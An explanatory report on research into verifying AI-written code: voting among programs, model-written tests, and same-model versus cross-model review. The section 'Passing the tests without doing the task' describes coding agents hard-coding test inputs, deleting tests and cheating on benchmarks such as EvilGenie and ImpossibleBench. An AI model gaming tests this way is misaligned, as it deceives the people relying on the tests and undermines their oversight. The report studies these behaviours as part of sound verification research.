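Mixed pairs, with one program written by a human and one by a model, did best on 3n+1 and on Factovisors, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another. In some comparisons, the model's program was less likely than usual to fail on inputs where the human's failed, so the two failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative covariance was possible.

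Pairs of human programs appear to beat pairs of model programs on Factors and Factorials, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, but this probably reflects only how many flawless programs each pool contained. The problem has 99 tests, so a program that fails just one has a failure rate of about 1 in 100. A pool can therefore average 1 in 100,000 only if almost every program in it is flawless.

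The human pool had 2,091 flawless programs. Adding two programs that each fail one test brings the pool to 2,093, with an average failure rate close to 1 in 100,000. If the two fail on different tests, a pair fails only when a random draw picks the same faulty program twice. The improvement factor then equals the size of the pool, which matches the 2,093 in the table. The models had 1,205 flawless programs, and adding one faulty program gives a factor of 1,206. The C results follow the same pattern, with factors of 897 and 384 from pools with 896 and 383 flawless programs.

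Without this filtering, the commercial models' programs for Factors and Factorials failed more than a fifth of the time on 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed a requirement, such as the exact format of the output. Pairing two model programs reduced failures by a factor of only about 1.15, because both usually made the same mistake. Pairing a model program with a human-written one reduced failures by a factor of about 8.

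Results at very low failure rates can be unstable. In one comparison on 3n+1, pairing a human program with one from an open-weight model gave an improvement factor of more than 2.9 million, whereas independent failures would have given 100,000. At the average failure rate in that comparison, 1 in 100,000, at least 95 per cent of the programs in each pool must have passed all 5,000 tests, so the result depends on whether the few faulty programs happen to fail on the same inputs. Almeida and colleagues call the figure deceptive. The evidence for mixed pairs is more convincing at higher failure rates, such as those for 3n+1 in the table.

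### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Ron and colleagues count the inputs on which a program fails, so cutting its failures from 10,469 to 419 is a large success. Nogueira and colleagues count whether a vote is right on every test, so the same change would not count as an improvement.

In Ron and colleagues' results, voting achieved about 66 per cent of the reduction in average failures that independence would have given, compared with 95 per cent for the students' programs. The share with no failures was 56 per cent for single programs and 68 per cent for votes, but would have been about 89 per cent for votes if failures had been independent. By this second measure, voting's effectiveness was about 0.37, close to Nogueira and colleagues' 0.43.

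The reduction in failures also depends on how a system combines its programs. Ron and colleagues' programs failed about 3 times less often in votes of three than alone, but would fail about 7 times less often in 1-out-of-2 pairs, where one correct program is enough. For the students' programs, the factors are 19 and 54. Almeida and colleagues' factors apply only where a single correct program can make the system safe, so they don't measure what voting would achieve.

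The choice of problems also affects the results. Nogueira and colleagues dropped problems that earlier models' programs had nearly always or rarely solved, because these would show little about which failures overlap. This leaves out easy work, where a single program would usually be enough, and work so hard that most programs would be wrong and voting would not help.

Nogueira and colleagues calculate the expected overlap by assuming that every test within a category is equally hard. Ron and colleagues, like Knight and Leveson, assume the same of their random inputs. By Eckhardt and Lee's theory, differences in difficulty alone would produce more joint failures than these calculations predict. An excess of joint failures could therefore arise because models share bad habits or because they would have found the same inputs hard in any case. Telling which requires people and models to attempt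 the same task, as they did with the anti-missile program and Almeida and colleagues' three problems.

All the tasks are small, and many are old. The students' programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and the contest problems need far less code than most commercial systems. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that solutions to their problems have long been available online, so they may have been in the models' training data. That would make the models look more competent than they would be on new work, and it could make their failures either more similar or less similar. A model that has learned that the input to the 3n+1 problem can list the larger number first avoids a mistake that many people made, but several models trained on the same faulty solution would all repeat its error.

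## Testing: do an agent's tests catch another agent's faults?

Unlike voting, a test can catch a mistake that most or all of the programs share, such as the agents' choice of the wrong circle. But the tester has to pick an input that triggers the fault and know the right answer for that input.

### An input and an answer

Suppose a coder has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and writes this:

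```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle number, which is the correct median if the list has an odd number of entries. If the list has an even number, the median is the average of the two middle numbers, but the function returns the larger one. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

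A tester with the same misunderstanding might write:

```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

This line, called an assertion, makes the test fail if the function returns anything but 3. The tester has chosen a good input, because an even number of entries triggers the fault. But the expected answer, 3, is the same wrong answer the function returns, so the test passes.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify tests by running them on both the faulty program and a correct one. For the median function, their four categories look like this:

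| Test | Faulty function | Correct function | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| `median([1, 2, 3]) == 2` | passes | passes | weak |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2` | fails | fails | invalid |

The weak test runs every line of the function, so its line coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) is 100 per cent, but it can't detect the fault.

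When models write tests, they seem to find the expected output harder to get right than the input. *Nexus* (2025) traced the cause of each incorrect test that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from task descriptions in seven collections. In every collection, about 80 per cent or more of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, found that failed assertions made up 64 per cent of the errors in tests by GPT-4o, Amazon Q and Llama 3.3. These models are old or weak, but the reason for the pattern still applies. It is easy to choose an input, such as a list with four entries, but working out the expected output, such as 2.5, requires solving the problem.

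### Tests written with and without the code

A tester who has read the median function may be more likely to write 3. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this matters in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They took tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three public collections of Python problems, and asked each of five models for ten programs per task. They ran the programs against the collections' tests and kept those that gave at least one wrong answer, leaving out any that crashed. They also left out programs that failed more than half the tests, since those faults would be too easy to find. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

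The models then wrote tests for these programs under four conditions:

- a fresh instance received only the task description
- a fresh instance received the description and the faulty program
- a fresh instance received only the faulty program
- the tester continued a coding session, in which the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier reply

The testers could repair tests that didn't compile, but they couldn't change an expected answer to match what the program did. Konstantinou and colleagues counted a fault as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

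Tests written from the task description alone detected 25 per cent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each model's detection rate fell from its rate with the description alone. The three middle columns cover attempts to reduce this loss by changing the prompt.

| Model | Description and code | Summarise the code first | Reason step by step | Check own tests | Coding session |
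|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Every model did worse when it could see the code. Asking the models to reason step by step before writing tests (chain-of-thought) made little difference for four of them and made GPT-4.1-mini considerably worse. Asking them to question and correct their own tests (chain-of-verification) didn't help much either. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini also detected fewer faults, even though Konstantinou and colleagues ran both with built-in reasoning switched on.

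The first and last columns are similar, so a fresh instance that receives the code does about as badly as one that continues the coding session. Starting a new context therefore helps only if it excludes the code. With each of the five models, tests written from both the description and the code were not significantly better than tests written from the code alone.

### Why seeing the code does harm

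Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains the loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it checked its own work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but detected fewer faults. Line coverage averaged 96 to 99 per cent for tests from the description and 95 to 99 per cent for tests from the coding session.

Konstantinou and colleagues also measured how often a test triggered a fault, whether or not its expected answer was right. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, although they detected the most. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't check the expected answers directly, but they suggest that seeing the code helped the models find inputs that trigger faults while leading them to expect the faulty answers.

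*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs in large language models generated code?* (2026) supplied inputs already known to trigger faults in model-written programs, along with explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. Models then wrote the expected answers, but the tests still detected at most about 30 per cent of the faults.

Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the MBPP experiment with Akli and colleagues' degraded task descriptions. Tests generated from these descriptions still beat tests generated from the original description plus the code, by 14.0 points when requirements were missing, 11.6 when the wording was vague and 10.6 when the formatting was altered.

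An agent could still use the code to find inputs without letting it influence the expected outputs. Sion and April propose freezing the specification-based tests before the tester reads the code. The tester may then add tests but can't change the earlier ones.

### How much a fresh tester leaves behind

Of every hundred of these faulty programs, about 86 pass the tests when the tester has seen the code, and about 75 pass when it has seen only the description. Keeping the code out of the tester's context is easy and worth doing, but it reduces the number of missed faults by only about an eighth.

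These were deliberately hard faults, so the 25 per cent isn't what a team should expect in ordinary work. Sion and April's fresh instance caught far more, but the faults in that study were seeded and a stronger model wrote the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues used mistakes that models had made while trying to do the task, which are closer to what a tester of agents' code would face.

Some of the escaped faults may also be reasonable readings of a vague task. For example, the official tests for MBPP's mixed-list task reject programs that return the largest number instead of the largest whole number, but a sensible tester would approve those programs unless it could ask whoever set the task what they meant.

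The same five models wrote both the programs and the tests, so shared misreadings probably account for part of the 75 per cent. The study can't show how much, because no model tested another model's programs.

### Tests that protect a fault

Teams often ask a model to write tests for existing code, so that the tests will fail if a later change breaks it. This is called regression testing, and it assumes that the existing code is correct. Charoosaei and colleagues examined what happens when the code is wrong, using 145 past changes to three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas).

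The researchers injected small faults into the changed code, such as a reversed comparison, and discarded any that the project's own tests caught. They kept a remaining fault only if a language model, given both the correct and faulty functions, could write a test that told them apart. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had it write a test for the changed lines. The model could revise its test up to six times to make it pass.

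| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test that passes only if the call raises that error.

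In the earlier step, a model with access to the right behaviour wrote a revealing test for every one of these faults, by construction, while a model with access only to the faulty behaviour did so for fewer than one in twenty. But the second model's instructions were to cover the changed lines and get the test to pass, which did little to direct it towards finding faults. Existing tools for this job keep only tests that pass, so they would have discarded all the revealing ones.

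Keeping the failing tests would also have caused a problem, because for every test that revealed a fault there were six to eight invalid ones, which would fail even on correct code. Somebody would have had to investigate every failure to find the few caused by real faults.

Fault-enforcing tests give no such warning, and most keep passing as the project changes. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 of them forward through the projects' later changes, and between 83 and 91 per cent still passed with the fault in place at the end. In nearly all the other cases, someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. If a developer fixes such a fault, the test fails on the corrected code, and the developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

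### Separate testers and different models

Scientific coding tasks can help show whether coding and testing require different strengths. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform under load. Each model wrote programs and, separately, tests. A test succeeded if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for it.

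The best coder wrote a correct program in 87.1 per cent of attempts, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6 per cent of the best tester's. A team that gives both jobs to its best coder could therefore end up with a mediocre tester.

Hamdi and colleagues also let six models run and revise their own programs, and examined 249 runs in which the agent finished but submitted a wrong program. According to the judge models that classified these runs, the agent's tests shared an error with its program in 28.5 per cent of them, covered too little in 73.1 per cent, and relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can also pass, in 70.3 per cent. A run could have more than one of these weaknesses. So most of these agents failed at least partly because they didn't test the right things, and a more thorough tester could have fixed that without being independent.

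Hamdi and colleagues then tried separate agents for coding and testing. They estimated how often three attempts at a task would all succeed. The estimate was 88.8 per cent with separate agents and at most 78.8 per cent for any single-agent arrangement. They call the result exploratory because they designed the split after studying the failures. It is based on 17 tasks with five attempts each.

Changing the tester's model as well as its context has had mixed results. When Sion and April used another company's model as the tester, it detected no more faults than a fresh instance of the builder's own model. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five initial sets of tests for each of four Python modules. A second tester then received a list of the seeded faults those tests had missed and wrote tests to catch them. When the second tester was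 also Claude Sonnet 5, it caught an average of 78 per cent of the listed faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra caught about 18 percentage points more, at less than a fifth of the cost.

This difference is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4 to 35 points, one of the twenty repetitions accounts for much of the gap, and part of it comes from technical failures such as replies that were cut short. In an earlier experiment, Otterson first found a very large advantage for the second company's model, but almost all of it came from an output limit that cut off the wordier model's replies. After correction, that experiment showed no clear difference.

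Both studies used seeded faults, such as a deleted line or a reversed comparison, which don't depend on how anybody reads the specification. They therefore don't test faults that come from misreading a requirement, where another model should help most. If Claude tends to misread a requirement, a different model might read it correctly and write a test with the right expected answer.

Models seem to have trouble testing the same files. In *TAM-Eval*, Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create, repair or update tests for 1,539 files from real projects. GPT-5 did best, but its pass rate was only 42 per cent, even with three attempts per file. Bruches and colleagues report that in general all the models failed on the same files, and that only one or two models failed on a few others. Most of these failures were tests that didn't run properly, so the files may have been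 awkward to work with, and the overlap doesn't show that the models misunderstood the code in the same way.

Sharing the coder's habits could even help a tester. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests missed a far larger share of the faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones. The paper's explanation is that models tend to make similar errors, and model-written tests concentrate on the same kinds of error. For example, a tester that tends to slip on empty lists may think to test with an empty list. But choosing the right input won't reveal the fault if the tester and the coder expect the same wrong output. Human-written faults may also have been missed more often because they are more varied and harder to find.

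### Human testers

None of these experiments gave human testers the same faulty programs and information, so it is hard to know how many of the missed faults a person would have caught. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) comes close to that comparison. It asked models for test cases that would expose faults in wrong solutions to algorithm problems. GPT-4.1 exposed 36.5 per cent of the faults and Qwen3-32B 43.8 per cent, and the paper reports a substantial gap between the models and human experts. The models are now more than a year old.

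*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) used real faults from Python projects and found that model-written and human-written tests had nearly equal coverage but detected faults at very different rates. The comparison favours the model because it had information about each bug, while the developers had written general-purpose tests without knowing which bug would turn up.

In Charoosaei and colleagues' study, the projects' own tests caught 78 per cent of injected faults in SciPy, 74 per cent in Qiskit and 21 per cent in pandas, counting only faults that either those tests or a model's test could catch. These rates are a rough guide to how well ordinary project tests do, and probably understate it, because the researchers chose changes that the existing tests didn't fully cover. Still, a team of agents would not need a perfect tester to match pandas' own tests in the areas the researchers examined.

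People may be less useful as a check on the agents' tests. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that having a programmer approve every expected answer before a team relies on it would reassure the team more than it would protect them from wrong answers.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far the coder has had no chance to react to the tests. In practice, a coding agent usually runs the tests, reads the failures and changes its program until they all pass. This makes the tests a target. Suppose the agent that wrote the median function can see a correct test, which requires 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. It could add these lines at the start of the function:

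```python
    if numbers == [1, 2, 3, 4]:
        return 2.5
```

Every visible test now passes, but the function still gives the wrong answer for other lists with an even number of entries. A test the agent has never seen, such as one that requires 25 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, would catch the fault.

Agents do take shortcuts like this. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems in which an agent could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files, and they observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Sion and April also point to ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specifications, so an agent can pass only by departing from the specification. Agents' shortcuts on those tasks included deleting tests.

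*SpecBench* (2026) measures the consequences on larger programs. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that each test one feature. Hidden tests combine the features, as a user would. For a shop, visible tests might check vouchers and refunds separately, and a hidden test might check the refund of an order partly paid for with a voucher.

The leading agents all passed nearly every test they could see but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates was larger for smaller models, and it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, or about 8 points for each doubling. A team that judges a large program by tests its agents can see will therefore overestimate how well the program works.

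*SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns the reward without doing what its users wanted. But an honest agent could also produce the gap by writing each feature correctly and failing to make the features work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, and looks for direct signs such as values copied from the tests. Gabor and colleagues found that a model reading the code was very good at spotting clear cases of cheating, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Whether the agent cheated matters when deciding whether to trust it, but in both cases the shop's customer gets the wrong refund.

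### Keeping some tests hidden

The straightforward remedy is to prevent the coder from reading or editing the tests used to decide whether to release a program. The coder still needs to know what to fix. In Sion and April's procedure, it receives only a counterexample: the input, what the program did and which requirement this broke. The tester doesn't share the test or suggest a repair, because a tester that repairs the program becomes a second coder.

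A counterexample still reveals a hidden input. An agent told that the list 10, 20, 30, 40 gives the wrong result could add another special case, and after enough rounds it would have seen many of the hidden inputs. A careful team would therefore save some tests for the end and never give the agent feedback from them, or have the tester choose new inputs each time.

Hiding a test stops the coder from fitting the program to it, but doesn't correct a wrong expected answer. If the tester shares the coder's mistaken idea of a median, the hidden test will require 30 instead of 25 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, and the original function will pass even though the coder never saw the test.

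## Review: does a second instance see what the first missed?

A reviewer that knows what a median is could catch the median fault by reading the code, even if every test expected the wrong answer. The faulty line returns one entry of the sorted list even when the list has two middle entries, and the reviewer could notice this without choosing a test input.

Reviewers also look for problems that ordinary tests don't show. Suppose the shop's till looks up a sale by pasting whatever the customer types as a receipt number into a database command. Tests with real receipt numbers pass, but a customer who types a command instead could read or delete other people's records. Or suppose the coder writes the policy's 30-day limit into six files. The till works until the owner changes the limit to 60 days and somebody updates only five of them. A reviewer may also notice that the code does something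 the owner never asked for. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes review as a check for defects and maintainability and as a way of passing on knowledge, but researchers have mostly measured how well models find defects.

### How many bugs human reviewers catch

Few studies measure what share of faults human reviewers find. In the railway signalling experiment, students who read the code found 57 per cent of the planted faults on average. According to *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Fagan showed in 1976 that structured inspections find more defects than informal walkthroughs.

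A fair comparison would give people and models the same changes to review, but none of the studies described here did that. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) came closest in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects, where programmers submit each change as a pull request for others to review before merging it into the main code. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half only afterwards. The researchers then gave review agents the original pull requests without telling the agents that each one contained a bug.

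The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6 per cent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 per cent of those discovered after the merge, or 71.9 per cent overall, counting only its five most serious comments. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent.

These figures don't include a human detection rate, because Yang and colleagues chose to collect equal numbers of the two kinds of bug. But they do show how good human reviewers would have to be to beat the agent. If people catch a share h of all the bugs that eventually come to light, the agent catches:

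0.796h + 0.642(1 − h) = 0.642 + 0.154h

The agent would catch more bugs than human reviewers if the humans catch less than about 76 per cent. If they catch 57 per cent, as the students did, the agent would catch 73 per cent. A person and the agent together would then miss about 15 per cent, compared with 11 or 12 per cent if their misses were independent, so bugs that are hard for people seem to be somewhat hard for agents too.

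The calculation leaves out false alarms and bugs that nobody found. It also relies on public code, which the models may have seen in training along with later fixes. The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on 800 tasks from one company's private code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this drop to more of the private bugs requiring knowledge of the wider project.

### Why a second instance might miss the same fault

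Suppose the instance that wrote the median function also explained, "For an even number of entries, the median is the upper of the two middle values." A second instance of the same model might approve the function for any of these reasons:

- **Self-preference.** It rates the code highly because the code is its own, or looks like its own.
- **Persuasion.** It reads the explanation and accepts it.
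- **Missing knowledge.** It doesn't know how to find the median of an even number of entries.

A fresh context removes the explanation but not the gap in knowledge. Self-preference could survive too if the model recognises its own style.

These causes call for different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because all of them end in the same approval.

### Whether models favour their own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models acting as judges favour their own output, and that models better at recognising their own writing favour it more strongly. This preference is harmful only when the model's own output is worse. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers, including programming problems. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being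 shown which model had written each answer.

Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. On the programming and factual tasks, when exactly one answer was right and the largest Qwen or Llama model chose its own, that choice was correct 81 to 89 per cent of the time. Models that scored higher at writing programs were also more accurate at picking the right one, with a correlation of 0.90.

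When a large model's own program was wrong and the other was right, however, it chose its own in roughly 50 to 75 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference, but missing knowledge could produce the same result. A model that computes the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 as 3 will prefer any program that returns 3, including its own.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests whether language-model judges favour their own answers. It compares a judge's votes when one answer is its own with its votes when both come from other models. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both cases, the cause is poor judgement rather than self-preference. Only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant after the paper corrected for this.

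The paper concludes that most reported self-preference comes from the design of the experiments, but how much remains is unclear because its two summaries contradict each other. The abstract attributes 89.6 per cent of the total self-preference to the examples that survived, while the lay summary says the effect is absent from 89.6 per cent of reported instances.

A model's preference for its own code may come from style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions to the same MBPP task. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2 per cent of the time, but two other judges, including DeepSeek, also chose Claude's about 64 per cent of the time. Once the researchers removed differences in surface style, no model significantly preferred its own code. Even before that change, DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

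Models don't seem to resist corrections to their own writing much either. In a June 2026 experiment, models from four families wrote texts that broke one of their instructions, and a program confirmed that a proposed edit would fix the problem. Each model then accepted or rejected the edit, either as the author in the original conversation or as a fresh instance. Over 85 comparisons, the gap between authors' and fresh instances' rejection rates was −5.1 percentage points (95 per cent interval −12.9 to +2.7). The experiment found no sign of self-preference, but it could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 points, and it tested prose instead of code.

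Self-preference is therefore a weak reason to avoid a reviewer that runs on the coder's model.

### What a shared conversation changes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) adds evidence that context affects a model's review. It found that models judged patches more favourably, and approved insecure ones more often, when the patches appeared to be their own, especially if the patches came from an earlier turn of the conversation.

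In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found a much smaller difference. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten talk scripts, all in Korean, and separate sessions planted five errors in each. The model found 28.3 per cent of the errors when it reviewed the work in its original conversation and 27.1 per cent in a fresh one. The fresh reviews raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference was not significant.

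This was only a weak test of persuasion, because other sessions had planted the errors and the original conversation contained no reasoning in their favour. If anything, that conversation could have reminded the model what the correct version looked like. The two kinds of review also differed in that the fresh instance didn't receive the original request.

A reviewer in a fresh context can still be misled by the coder. In some of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined, agents trusted misleading code comments or pull request descriptions. Removing the conversation therefore isn't enough if the coder's claims still reach the reviewer through comments or descriptions. But withholding every description would cause another problem, because the reviewer needs to know what the change is for.

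### Same-model and cross-model review

The main argument for choosing a different model as the reviewer is that it may know something the first model doesn't. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. A fresh instance of each model then reviewed every program without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version.

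| Coder | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Faulty programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

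A second instance of GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of the faulty programs the first had written. Those faults can't all have come from a lack of knowledge. Some were probably slips, which a second run of the same model can catch.

Claude fixed five more of GPT-5.5's programs than GPT-5.5 did, but this may only show that Claude is the better programmer. The reviewers could replace a program entirely, which made them second coders. Claude's success rate was 89.7 per cent when it reviewed GPT-5.5's programs and 91.4 per cent when it wrote its own. The combination cost almost twice as much as Claude working alone.

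When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed as many as Claude did but broke over four times as many. In one case it replaced a working method with one that failed the hidden tests. Xiang and colleagues note that their instructions always required the reviewer to return a program, which may have encouraged rewriting. A reviewer that could only object would have done less damage, though each mistaken objection would still have held up a correct program.

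#### How far their findings overlap

In Song's study, the reviewers listed errors instead of rewriting the work. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the Python code, and fresh instances of it found 36.7 per cent of the planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 40.0 per cent but raised more false alarms. Two cheaper models from Google were not clearly better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

Across all 30 items, one fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. They had 35 in common, or 41 per cent of the 85 that either found. If they had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24. The two models therefore missed the same errors more often than chance would predict, but less often than two reviews by the same model. On average, two fresh Claude reviews shared 52 per cent of their combined finds, compared with 46 per cent for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4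 review.

The mixed pair found 85 errors, or 56.7 per cent of the total, while two Claude reviews found 64, or 42.7 per cent. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. In a comparison on 145 errors, they found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Much of the mixed pair's gain over two Claude reviews may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models from different companies.

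The size of the gain is also unreliable. These figures use the best of three Claude runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's raw output. Song also excluded one run because 92 per cent of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had saved them.

Two other reports support the same conclusion, though neither carries much weight as independent evidence. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex. In each set, the model that hadn't written the code found more of the serious bugs, although all the detection rates were between 50.5 and 62.0 per cent. In six of eight bug categories, the model whose code had the larger share of that kind of bug was also worse at finding it, as would be expected if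 it lacked the relevant knowledge. But Caridad works for Greptile, which sells automated code review and has turned this finding into a product feature.

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, studied one software team that had several models review the same changes. Of the 154 confirmed defects, 87 (56.5 per cent) were found by only one model. The typical overlap between two models was about 37 per cent, which Stone takes as a sign that their errors are uncorrelated.

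The number is less striking than it looks, because two independent reviewers that each found half of the defects would have 33 per cent of their combined finds in common. The list of defects also came almost entirely from the models' own reports, so it omits any that they all missed, and one of the reviewing models helped to draft it. No model reviewed the same change twice under the same conditions, so Stone can't show that adding a different model finds more defects than running the first one again.

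### Reviewing code that has already passed its tests

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested reviewers on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed their original tests. The researchers then applied stricter tests, checked the results by hand, and judged 55 patches wrong and 35 correct.

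Three Claude models reviewed each patch. They could read the whole project and run their own tests, but had no access to the internet or the official fix. The table shows the share of wrong patches that each model accepted at its low and high effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
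| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews (8.6 per cent).

The benefit to users depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. Shen and colleagues found that the stricter tests reject 16.7 per cent of the Django patches that pass the original ones. Suppose a team has Opus review 1,000 such patches at high effort, and that it raises false alarms at the average rate. It would accept about 75 of the 167 wrong patches and 761 of the 833 correct ones, reducing the share of wrong patches in the released code from 16.7 to 9.0 per cent. It would also reject 72 correct patches along with the 92 wrong ones, so somebody would have to check which rejections were justified.

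Some of the missed faults may not be faults, because the task descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. When Shen and colleagues left those patches out, they could no longer show that high effort was better than low. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that has a model review every change. All the reviewers were Claude models, so the study doesn't compare same-model with cross-model review.

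The agents in Yang and colleagues' study did better, finding 64.2 per cent of the bugs that remained after the merge. Those bugs had been serious enough for somebody to report and fix, and agents had more trouble finding less severe ones. A bug also counted as found if any of the top five comments identified it, even if the agent would have approved the change.

Yang and colleagues improved these results by 4.7 per cent by using several reviewing agents, at 5.55 times the cost. Telling a single agent to explore the project more thoroughly improved them by 5.8 per cent and cost only 10 per cent more.

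### How agents review one another on GitHub

When a coding agent's work on the code-sharing site GitHub gets an automated review, the reviewer usually belongs to the same product as the agent. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests that coding agents made between January 2024 and April 2026. At least one automated reviewer had commented on 248,641 of them, or 8.8 per cent. Of these, 208,145 had a reviewer from the same product as the author and 45,269 had one from a different product, with some receiving both kinds of review.

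Three of the four products with enough data left more comments, on average, on their own pull requests than on those of other products, whereas one might expect fewer if they reviewed their own work leniently. GitHub's Copilot, for example, averaged 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on others. The averages were higher because a few pull requests attracted very many comments, and the distributions otherwise overlapped heavily. The fourth product, OpenAI's Codex, commented about equally on both.

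These counts don't show which reviewer finds more defects. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no list of the real defects in the code, and a larger or worse change would get more comments from any reviewer. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several, so the comparison doesn't separate review by the same model from review by a different one. A person may also have reviewed any of these pull requests.

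The number of comments a reviewer posts depends heavily on its instructions. Caridad found that GPT-5.5 usually posted one or two comments per review and sometimes left out a bug that it had identified in its reasoning. When told to aim for seven to ten, it reported many more of the known bugs. A comment can be useful without naming the main defect, so *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) scores reviewers separately on how many of their comments are useful and how often they identify the known defect.

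### Which parts of human review agents can do

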